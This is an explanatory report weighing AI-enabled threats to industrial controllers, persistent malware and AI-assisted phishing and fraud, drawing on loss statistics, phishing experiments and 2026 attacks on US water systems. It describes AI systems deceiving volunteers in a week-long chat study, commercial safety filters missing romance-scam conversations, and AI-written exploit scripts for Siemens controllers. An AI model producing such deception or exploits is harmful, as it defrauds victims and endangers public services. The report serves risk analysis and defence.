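# Which Near-Term AI-Enabled Cyber Threats Matter Most: Industrial Controllers, Persistent Malware, or Phishing and Fraud

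## The three threats and how they can be compared

AI-enabled cyber threats are attacks on computer systems or their users in which the attacker uses artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work. Much of the debate about them concerns three kinds of attack. Attackers can use AI to help tamper with the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and power equipment, to write malicious software that stays inside a network for months, or to deceive people by email or telephone into sending money or giving up passwords. Security researchers disagree about which deserves the most attention, and some think the question is poorly framed.

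The ranking matters because money and staff go to whichever threat comes first. A water company that can afford only one project this year may have to choose between training its accounts staff and isolating its pumping stations from outside networks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) names four groups who need such comparisons: defenders deciding what to fix, evaluators deciding which tests of AI systems to build, AI companies deciding whether to release a model, and policymakers setting limits on risk. Government agencies face the same choice when they issue warnings, because their readers have limited attention.

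Which threat is judged most important also affects the safeguards on AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model would enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. A model could write flawless fraudulent emails in many languages and still be far below that threshold, so someone who thinks fraud is the main danger would set a different one.

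### Three examples

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor sends the water level to the PLC, which starts the pump when the level falls below a target, called the set point, and stops it once the level is high enough. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), and notes that small systems built around a PLC generally run with minimal human involvement. An intruder who changes the set point can therefore overflow the tank or run it dry without physical access to the pump. If the intruder also falsifies the level on the operator's screen, nobody at the plant has any reason to step in.

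Persistent malware is malicious software built to stay in a system, or to keep returning to it, over a long period. Suppose technicians at an engineering firm find a malicious program on a clerk's computer, delete it, restart the machine and change the clerk's password. Two weeks later the intruder is back, because a second copy sat on a server that nobody checked. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes persistence as keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Intruders may do nothing visible with that access for most of the time they have it. A state, for instance, may keep it in reserve to cause disruption later, which analysts call pre-positioning.

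The deception case needs no malicious software. A builder's accounts office receives an email that appears to come from its usual timber supplier. The email quotes a real order and gives a new bank account, and the clerk pays. The builder's computers may have worked perfectly throughout. Phishing means deceiving a person by message or call into giving up money, passwords or access. It is called business email compromise when the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.

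### From the office network to the plant

The clerks' computers belong to information technology (IT), the machines and networks that hold an organisation's records and correspondence. The PLC belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes, which is harder to update and restart when defenders suspect trouble. Office staff can restart a machine or install an update the same evening. In a plant, NIST explains, a restart may interrupt the process, so owners plan outages days or weeks ahead and test every update thoroughly first. OT equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for IT, and many OT systems lack encryption, error logs or even password protection.

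Isolation used to make up for some of this. Older plants ran specialised equipment on networks that connected to nothing else. Owners have since connected those networks to office networks so that managers can see production figures and engineers can log in remotely. They have also replaced much of the specialised equipment with standard computers and network technology.

The usual route into a plant follows that link. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, describe a campaign in two stages. In the first stage, the attacker breaks into the office network, perhaps with a phishing email or a stolen remote login, and sets up several ways of returning in case the defenders find one. The attacker also collects documents, since much of the information about a plant's process and engineering is on ordinary corporate machines or with a supplier. In the second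 stage, the attacker designs an attack for that particular site, tests it on similar equipment, and delivers it. Months may pass between collecting the documents and delivering the attack, and defenders have little chance of noticing the preparations because the design and testing normally happen on the attacker's own premises.

Some owners connect controllers directly to the internet, which lets an attacker bypass the office network. The attacker can then reach the equipment but still needs to understand what it does. Assante and Lee considered this understanding most of the difficulty. They argued that disrupting a control system is far easier than making a physical process do something chosen in advance, because every plant has its own design and safety systems. They wrote that in 2015, and one of the main disputes now is how much of the missing knowledge AI can supply.

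A 2022 advisory for plant owners from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA gave a compatible account. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), it described attackers as choosing an intended effect and a target before they gather intelligence, build tools or gain access. In a sabotage campaign, then, the phishing email serves a goal the attackers chose much earlier.

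### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, sorted by the goal that each method serves. Its main list has fifteen goals. For comparing the three threats, four stages are enough:

- **Getting in:** the attacker gains a first foothold, such as one employee's account.
- **Staying in:** the attacker makes sure that a restart or a new password will not end the access.
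- **Moving:** the attacker explores the network, obtains higher permissions and reaches the machines that matter.
- **Acting:** the attacker steals, alters or destroys something, or interrupts a service.

Real intrusions are less orderly. Attackers repeat some stages and leave out others, as Murray and colleagues point out.

Phishing is mainly a way to get into a network, and CISA lists spearphishing among the techniques for gaining a foothold. Persistence lets the attacker stay there, while manipulating a controller is the effect the attacker came to achieve. MITRE's separate list for industrial control systems also includes persistence, as a goal distinct from impairing the physical process. The three threats are therefore not parallel categories, and none of them covers the stage in which the attacker moves through the network.

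A single attack can involve all three threats, which makes it hard to count their losses separately. Suppose an engineer at a water company opens a phishing email, and the intruder stays for eight months, crosses into the plant network and changes a set point. Specialists in phishing, malware and control systems could each reasonably count the whole loss under their own heading. Murray and colleagues met this problem when they started from an existing list of attack types. They noted that phishing "is just one step of an attack" and compared complete attacks instead.

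The false timber invoice is the exception, because the deception is the entire crime and the attacker doesn't need to enter the builder's network. "Phishing and fraud" therefore includes both a step in many attacks and a complete attack. Figures for money lost to fraud and for intrusions that began with an email measure different things, even when both are labelled "phishing".

### Baseline, uplift and the size of the attacker

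The baseline is the level of attacks and losses that would exist without AI. Uplift is the increase over the baseline that AI causes in the number, success or damage of attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the paper by Murray and colleagues, uses the baseline as the reference point for every estimate of uplift. An attack does not count as uplift just because the criminal used AI. If the clerk would have paid the same invoice written by hand, AI saved the criminal time but did not increase the builder's loss.

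Once attackers use AI routinely, nobody can observe the baseline. Murray and colleagues reconstruct it mostly from slightly older statistics, from before AI use among attackers became widespread, and have specialists check the results. That seems reasonable, but it means that every figure for uplift includes a guess about what attackers would now do without AI.

Researchers can measure parts of uplift more directly. In an uplift study, they compare what one group of people can do with access to a model with what another group can do without it. They can also test a model's own skill on a cyber range, a simulated network where they can run attacks safely and repeatably. Both methods measure ability, which is only one factor in harm. There is also no agreed level of uplift that should cause concern. The developer's threshold for software flaws depends on "material uplift", and *Evaluating AI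 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises it for not quantifying "material".

Uplift also depends on who receives it. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, devised a scale of operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which compare each operation to a team with a certain amount of time and money:

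| Level | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
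| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

The levels describe operations, so a capable group doing a low-priority job counts as OC2 for that job. According to RAND, the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. RAND acknowledges that combining skill, money, staff and infrastructure into one scale is a simplification.

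The three threats tend to involve attackers at different OC levels. In their scenarios, Murray and colleagues assign phishing with invoice fraud to OC1, sabotage of infrastructure to OC4, and espionage with malware that keeps changing its form to OC5. AI could change this. If it let OC2 attackers do OC4 work, many more people could sabotage a plant, even if the best attackers gained nothing.

### Expected harm

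A common way to put unlike threats on one scale is to multiply how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs:

E = N × P × h

Here E is the expected harm per year, N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage per success. Murray and colleagues use the same structure but split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker.

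In an invented example, criminals send 10,000 false invoices a year to firms in some region. One in a hundred is paid, and the average loss is $20,000, so expected harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $20,000, or $2 million a year. AI then lets the criminals send twice as many invoices and makes each one more convincing, which raises P from 1% to 1.5%. The damage per success stays the same. Expected harm is now 20,000 × 0.015 × $20,000, or $6 million a year. It has tripled because the two increases multiply (2 × 1.5 = 3). The baseline is $2 million and the uplift is $4 million.

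For an intrusion with several stages, P is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a plant's office network, then an 80% chance of staying, a 50% chance of reaching the controllers and a 5% chance of producing the intended physical effect. The chance of completing the attack is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, which is 1%. An AI system that wrote emails that always worked could at most double this, because the emails already work half the time. One that raised the chance of producing the physical effect from 5% to 50% would multiply it by ten. AI therefore has the most room to increase P at the stage least likely to succeed, provided that it can supply the skill that stage requires.

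Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore partial successes because they require every step to succeed. They also express all damage in US dollars for simplicity, while accepting that cyber attacks can cause psychological and physical harm and may even kill people. Readers cannot use the formula to decide whether a poisoned water supply and a stolen payment should be measured in the same currency.

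### Four meanings of "matters most"

Even people who agree on every number can disagree about the ranking, because "matters most" has at least four meanings.

It can mean the largest present loss, that is, the highest E this year. By this measure, a type of fraud that criminals perfected decades ago could rank first even if AI contributes little to it.

"Matters most" can mean the largest uplift from AI, measured as either a ratio or an amount. An attack whose yearly cost rises from $100,000 to $1 million has grown tenfold and added $900,000. The cost of the false invoices only tripled, from $2 million to $6 million, but that added $4 million.

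Others are thinking of the worst plausible event. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year to sabotage a regional water system, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $600 million of damage. Expected harm is 10 × 0.001 × $600 million, or $6 million a year, the same as for the AI-assisted invoices. But the invoice losses come $20,000 at a time, while the sabotage causes no damage in about 99 years out of 100 and $600 million of damage in the remaining year.

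For somebody with a budget, the threat that matters most is probably the one where extra defence reduces harm the most per additional dollar or hour. Even an enormous threat can be a poor place to spend more if defenders have already taken the cheap precautions or if no available defence works well. A clerk can stop a false invoice in five minutes by telephoning the supplier on a number already on file, whether a person or a machine wrote the invoice. Defences that act early in an intrusion can also prevent several different effects at once.

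There are five main views on which threat matters most. Some people put phishing and fraud first, because they already take money from many victims and AI makes convincing deception easier. Others put industrial controllers first, because tampering with them can injure people or cut off water and power. A third group is most concerned about persistent malware, because hidden access allows an intruder to steal for months or wait and strike at a chosen moment. Sceptics think AI has changed little so far, and that attackers mostly do what they did before, only somewhat faster. A fifth group ranks automated intrusion above all three threats, meaning AI that carries out every stage of an attack with few people directing it.

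## The case for putting phishing and fraud first

One reason to rank phishing and fraud first is that online fraud already costs Americans billions of dollars a year. Most of the work of committing it is researching a target, writing to them plausibly and keeping a conversation going, and AI systems are already good at all three.

The people targeted are also hard to protect. A software company can repair a known flaw on millions of machines with an update, but there is no equivalent fix for human judgement. Fraud exploits habits people need in ordinary life, such as obliging a manager or trusting an affectionate friend. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) argues that human judgement is as easy to exploit as it was 20 years ago, while the tools for exploiting it improve every year.

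Most researchers whose work supports this view study fraud by itself and don't rank it against sabotage or malware. The ranking comes from reading their results alongside the official loss figures.

### Present losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed just over a million complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85%, of the 2025 losses.

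Investment fraud was the largest category at $8.6 billion, and $7.2 billion of it went into fake cryptocurrency investments. Business email compromise came second, with $3.0 billion across 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion, 59% more than the year before, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000.

Victims reported losing only $32 million to ransomware (malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the owner pays) and $19 million to other malware. The gap between these losses and fraud is smaller than it looks. The FBI acknowledges that its ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and that some organisations give no amount at all. IC3's list of crime types also has no entry for sabotage of industrial equipment, so victims' complaints measure stolen payments fairly well but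 capture hardly any of the damage to such equipment. Even so, fraud would still rank first by present loss unless the other losses were very heavily undercounted.

### What AI changes at each stage of a fraud

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best description of how a large fraud operation divides its work. It draws on interviews with five victims and 145 people from inside the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Low-level workers make the first contact and build trust, then hand the victim to senior staff, who take the money.

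**Choosing victims.** Workers in the compounds use the first few conversations to learn a person's job, family, daily schedule and investing experience. They drop people who have little money or too many doubts. In email fraud, AI can do this research before any contact. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for a named person, read two to five sources and wrote a profile. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it described the wrong person. Doing the same job by hand took the researchers about 23 minutes per target.

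**Writing in any language.** Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in their interviews in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they asked said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers paste in a rough draft to have it polished, or a victim's messages to get a reply. They also use it to translate, which lets a compound in Myanmar write to victims in Arabic, Spanish or Italian. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) points out that AI can also help phishing emails evade filters, because many filters recognise messages that somebody has already reported, and a model can word every message differently.

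**Holding long conversations.** Building trust takes weeks of daily messages, which makes it the most labour-intensive part of the scam. Some compounds were testing whether one worker could use AI to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues found no compound that had fully automated the trust-building stage with AI.

**Imitating voices and faces.** A deepfake is a synthetic recording or live image that imitates a real person. The FBI describes criminals who clone a relative's voice to fake an emergency, clone an executive's voice to request a wire transfer, and fake celebrity endorsements for investment clubs. In the compounds, workers routinely use face-swapping software on short video calls to reassure doubtful victims.

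Deepfakes can help a payment fraud succeed even after the target has become suspicious. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the British engineering firm Arup, had received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The call overcame the employee's doubts, and the employee transferred about US$25 million. The scheme was ordinary business email compromise, much like the false timber invoice.

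**Taking and moving the money.** AI has changed this stage least. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates give it only to their most skilled people, because one clumsy reply can waste weeks of preparation. Senior staff also manage the fake investment platform and launder the proceeds through long chains of transactions. AI doesn't save much on the platform, since one trafficked worker had heard that a copy cost a little over $200. Payments also have to get past banks. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on a test email from Heiding and Lermen told them that his bank had recently declined a transaction that would have lost him money in a real scam.

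AI therefore helps most with the stages that use the most people. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. A syndicate that automated those stages could run the same number of scams with far fewer workers, or keep its workers and run many more scams. It would still need its specialists for the final stage, and the number of victims they can handle may become the new limit.

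### The economics of tailored fraud

Criminals have always been able to write a convincing personal message, but it was rarely worth their time. A simple formula for the profit on one message is

profit = p × L − c

where p is the chance that the recipient loses money, L is the amount lost and c is the cost of preparing the message.

As an invented example, suppose one recipient in 1,000 loses $2,000, so each message brings in $2 on average. If a person spends $10 worth of time researching and writing each message, the criminal loses an average of $8 per message. If a model does the same job for $0.05, the criminal gains an average of $1.95.

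At $10 a message and the same success rate, the criminal breaks even only with victims who lose $10,000 or more, which means executives, accounts departments and the rich. At $0.05, the break-even loss falls to $50, so nearly everyone with a bank account is worth targeting individually. The messages can even be less convincing than a person's, because with losses of $2,000 they break even if only one recipient in 40,000 falls for them.

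Heiding and colleagues did a similar calculation with estimates taken from their own experiment and from industry. They valued a successful fraud at $136 and assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. An email written by a human expert and one written by AI would then each bring in about $1.70, because recipients clicked on both equally often. The expert's email took 30 minutes to prepare, while the AI email took one minute of a person's time and about five cents in fees. The expert would therefore make $31 an hour less than the average US wage, and the AI user $66 an hour more. Building the AI tool cost an estimated $16,000 in labour, which the criminal would recover after about 10,000 targets.

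These profits are too high, as the researchers concede. They borrowed the 2.35% from legitimate marketing because they could find no credible figure for crime, and they left out all the work that comes after a click. About half of recipients clicked in the experiment, so if a person had to spend ten minutes on everyone who clicked, the average email would take more than six minutes instead of one. The AI user's advantage of $66 an hour would become a loss of about $19. At the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which the researchers also considered, the criminal would still come out about $10 an hour ahead.

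The profit therefore depends on cheap labour for the follow-up, or on automating the follow-up too. Cheap labour has held back automation in the scam compounds. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than paying AI companies for the same volume of conversation. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as model prices fall and police raids make crowded compounds riskier to run. If they are right, AI could replace forced labour in these scams while increasing the number of people defrauded.

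### Whether tailored emails work

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular recipient. The experiment behind the profit estimates is now mainly of historical interest, but it set the terms of the debate. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through university campuses, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They assigned the participants at random to four groups and recorded who clicked on a link:

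| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

The groups had only about 25 people each, so a gap of ten or even twenty points between AI and human experts could easily have gone unnoticed, yet many people took the result as proof that AI had caught up. The experts were also at a disadvantage, because they wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The experiment does show fairly clearly that both beat ordinary spam. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same sample and click rates, so it doesn't count as a replication.

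Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 addresses at a German university as part of its regular security training. They started with only the email addresses. For about half of them, a web search found public information, which language models condensed into a profile and used to write a personal email, usually about a conference, seminar or possible collaboration. The others received a generic message. The researchers also wrote personal emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen people, spending seven minutes on each.

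| Email | Delivered | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by hand | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Here the human author did more than twice as well as the AI, although the exact ratio is uncertain with only 99 delivered emails. AI was no better than people at writing generic messages, but it could write personal ones to thousands of people for about $0.03 each.

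The headline result, that personal AI emails nearly tripled the click rate, probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public profile, and they may differ from colleagues who do. As a control, the researchers also sent generic emails to some staff with profiles. Those groups clicked between 3.3% and 7.6% of the time, averaging about 6%. Compared with them, personalisation less than doubled the click rate.

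Even so, AI emails cost less per click. At the Russian wage from the earlier profit estimates, seven minutes of work costs about $0.64, so each click on a human-written email costs about $2.60, compared with about $0.30 for an AI email. The model is therefore the better choice for a criminal who will settle for anybody at the university, though writing the email personally is still better for reaching one particular finance director.

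The test's conditions could have skewed its results in either direction. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which presumably made them more careful. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, although the filter caught only one of 3,949 when the researchers tested it. The team used fairly small models on its own hardware, partly for privacy, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial. An attacker with one of the best models of late 2026 could probably do better than 10%, but nobody has published a test of that size to show by how much.

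Unexpectedly, people with the most public information about them clicked least, at about 6%, compared with more than 12% for those with less. The models used facts directly when they had only a few, but when they had many they paraphrased and drifted off the subject, and the emails became vaguer. People with large public profiles may also be warier.

For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans to rate AI-written phishing emails that used up to four levels of personal information, from the name of the workplace to a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised the convincingness score by only 2.4 points out of 100, and raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%. Details that fitted a person's routine helped, while wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. As the emails became more personal, people who said they would not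 click also became less likely to say they would report the message and more likely to say they would delete it. If real employees do the same, security teams will get less warning of the more convincing emails. But everyone in the survey knew that the emails were fake, and stated intentions are a poor guide to behaviour in a busy inbox.

### Older people and long conversations

Older people lose more money to fraud than university staff and students do. In 2025, Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

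The researchers describe these 12 people as "compromised", which is too strong, since they only opened a web page. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI emails work better on older people than ordinary scam emails do. It does show that emails a model can produce for almost nothing get clicks from a group that reported $7.7 billion in losses in 2025.

Most of the money is lost to long scams, and for those the only direct evidence is a small experiment by Gressel and colleagues. They asked volunteers to chat by text with two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One stranger was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that made typing errors, paused before answering and went offline at night, and the volunteers did not know it was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless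 app.

Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did as the AI asked and 18% did as the human asked. They also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One described it as a very good listener. Some briefly doubted that the AI was a person, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. When it made an obvious mistake, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, they readily accepted its excuse that it was forgetful.

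This result is striking, but it rests on the choices of 22 people. Every volunteer talked to both partners, so the experiment did not randomly assign people to an AI or a human. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university recruits with two days of training, and the researchers expect real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat, to do better. Ten of the 32 people who had enrolled dropped out. Judging by these results, an AI from early 2025 could probably keep up a friendly deception for a week about as well as a lightly trained person, and perhaps better. The study did not test whether the AI could then persuade someone to hand over their savings, and no ethics board would let researchers test that directly.

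Friendly conversation is also difficult for AI companies to police. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial safety filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and the filters detected none of them. But one of the filters flagged nearly all of a set of simulated tax scams, in which the scammer makes threats. In romance-baiting, almost every message before the request for money could have come from a kind person.

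Company safety policies mostly deal with dangers other than phishing and fraud, such as the software flaws in the threshold mentioned earlier. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's policy as an exception because it starts from harmful outcomes, including large-scale fraud.

### How much of the loss AI causes

None of this proves that AI is responsible for much of the $17.7 billion. The FBI's 2025 figures include a separate count of complaints that mention AI, which IC3 had not recorded in the previous two years. These 22,364 complaints involved losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

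| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses with a reference to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
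| All crime types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Cloned-voice calls from a "relative" in distress get a great deal of publicity, but they account for only about $5 million.

The usual reply is that victims can't tell whether AI was used, which is reasonable. A person may notice that a celebrity's lips don't match the words in a video, but a well-written email looks the same whoever wrote it. That could explain why business email compromise, which depends heavily on writing, has one of the lowest shares in the table. The insider interviews are consistent with this, since every compound worker whom Gressel and colleagues asked was using AI on victims who had no means of knowing it. The FBI also argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the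 same if the criminals had used no AI in the remaining cases.

The count could also be too high, because it covers any complaint with AI-related information, and some of those may be about scams that merely advertised an AI trading product. It also doesn't measure uplift, since some of these victims might have paid even if the scammers had not used AI.

Another common reply is that most victims never report their losses to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the reported figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's. Accounting for under-reporting therefore strengthens the argument from present loss but leaves AI's share at around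 4%.

The trend in reported losses fits this view less well. Losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of about 57% a year, and ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November 2022. They then doubled to $20.9 billion by 2025, which is about 27% a year. Losses therefore grew faster before criminals had good language models than they have since, so the trend doesn't show AI causing a surge. However, the pandemic and the spread of cryptocurrency could account for much of the earlier growth, and nobody knows whether losses would have levelled off after 2022 without AI.

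The experiments can't fill the gap, because they measure clicks and installed apps. IC3 received 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing in 2025, with an average loss of about $1,100, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise. People lose large sums when they authorise a payment, often after a long exchange, and a click is at most the first step. If AI doubles the number of clicks but banks, colleagues and relatives stop most of the extra victims from paying, losses will rise by a much smaller proportion.

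Probably the best answer from supporters of this view is that existing losses are so large that even a small effect from AI would matter. If AI is responsible for 5% of reported fraud losses, it accounts for nearly $900 million a year in the United States alone. A threat with a small baseline would have to grow many times over to add as much. Most of the objections above don't undermine this argument, although the 5% is only an illustration and the true figure could be lower.

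This case is based only on financial losses. Someone could accept every figure here and still worry more about industrial controllers, because an attack on them could leave a town without water.

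## The case for putting industrial controllers first

The main reason for ranking industrial controllers above fraud is that an attack on them can wreck machinery that takes months to replace or injure the people working next to it. Supporters of this view add that many controllers are old, badly protected and reachable from the internet, and that AI can now supply some of the specialist knowledge that most attackers lacked. Only this last claim is about AI, and nearly all the evidence for it dates from 2026.

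### Why the damage is different

Suppose an intruder stops a town's water pumps and the repairs cost $50,000. The repair bill is less than half the average reported loss from business email compromise, but 20,000 residents, the hospital and the fire service go without running water for two days. The residents also have no way of checking the water company's controllers, as a clerk can check a suspicious invoice by calling the supplier.

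Recovery can also be slower. A company can restore deleted files from a backup within hours or days. If an attack burns out a large pump or a transformer, someone has to build a new one, ship it and install it.

Many controllers were not designed to resist attack. The designers of older ones assumed that anyone who could reach a controller worked at the plant, so an attacker may not need to find a software flaw. The cybersecurity company Forescout points out that several well-known attacks manipulated controllers through the same communication channels that engineers use to program them.

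### Reaching a controller and choosing the effect

An intruder who reaches a controller can read its settings or send it instructions. Assante and Lee argued that producing a chosen physical effect takes much more knowledge. For example, an intruder who gets into the PLC of a town's water tank may find only a long list of unlabelled numbers. One is the set point, and another might be the pump's running hours. Changing them at random will probably stop the pump or set off an alarm. To burst a pipe, the intruder would have to know which number controls the pressure, how much pressure the pipe can take and how soon an operator would notice.

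Dangerous processes usually have a separate safety system. Its controllers shut the process down when pressure or temperature passes a limit, whatever the main controller is doing. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion has to defeat both the main controller and the safety system.

The best-known attacks on control systems all happened before attackers had useful AI, and they show roughly how much work such attacks take without it. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, altered the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing operators normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the same type.

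In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had entered the office networks months earlier through phishing emails, and they opened the circuit breakers remotely with the operators' own software. Staff restored power within about six hours, partly by closing breakers by hand. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

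The attackers behind Triton, malicious software found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, reached the plant's safety controllers. They then made a mistake that caused the safety system to shut the plant down, which led the owners to discover them.

Well-resourced groups carried out all of these attacks, and only Stuxnet is known to have destroyed much equipment. The Ukrainian attackers had the easiest task because they only had to open breakers to cut the power, and turning something off requires far less knowledge of a process than breaking it does.

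### Controllers on the open internet

Attacks in the summer of 2026 showed that an intruder can disable many controllers at once. In late July, a coordinated intrusion knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (Stanciuc, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*, 2026). Michigan then reported attacks on nine of its systems, although an official said that all were operating safely (Scripps News, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026). By 3 August, attacks had been reported in seven states and the FBI had issued an alert (Shea, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*, 2026). The reported total later rose to dozens of utilities in at least 12 states (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, 2026).

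Suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran, with which the United States was at war. Federal agencies had already warned in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from several manufacturers. The public evidence linking Iran to the Minnesota attacks was weaker. A memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but did not directly tie it to the incident, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026). Three weeks later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the attacks as the suspected work of Iran-linked groups.

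These attacks considerably strengthen the case for putting controllers first if threats are ranked by present harm. Attackers sabotaged dozens of water utilities within about two weeks, when such sabotage had seemed like a rare event that only a few states would attempt. The victims were a tiny fraction of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, but they were ordinary local utilities with no obvious strategic value.

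The attacks are much weaker evidence about AI. Forescout cites them as proof that attackers don't need sophisticated methods when controllers are exposed to the internet. CISA's main advice to the utilities was to take that equipment offline, which would also have been the right advice ten years ago. If people could have done all this without AI, the damage is part of the baseline and shouldn't be attributed to AI.

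Connecting controllers directly to the internet can make a successful attack much more likely, even without AI. In the invented plant attack described earlier, the intruder had a 20% chance of getting through the office network to the controllers and then a 5% chance of producing the intended effect, or 1% overall. If the owner connects the controllers directly to the internet, the first figure rises to nearly 100% and the overall chance to nearly 5%.

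### Attack scripts written with AI

The best official evidence that attackers are using AI against controllers comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published on 19 August 2026 by the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The S7 series is a large family of controllers from the German manufacturer Siemens. Some models date from the 1990s, and Stuxnet attacked two of the product lines.

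The agencies described attackers who use internet scanning services to look for S7 controllers in the United States that run outdated software or have weak or default passwords. The attackers then have AI write scripts (short programs) that exploit known weaknesses, using public information about each controller model. They revise the scripts quickly and disguise them as ordinary monitoring software. They have used these scripts to read from and write to controllers' memory. The main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings, and the targeted models include safety controllers.

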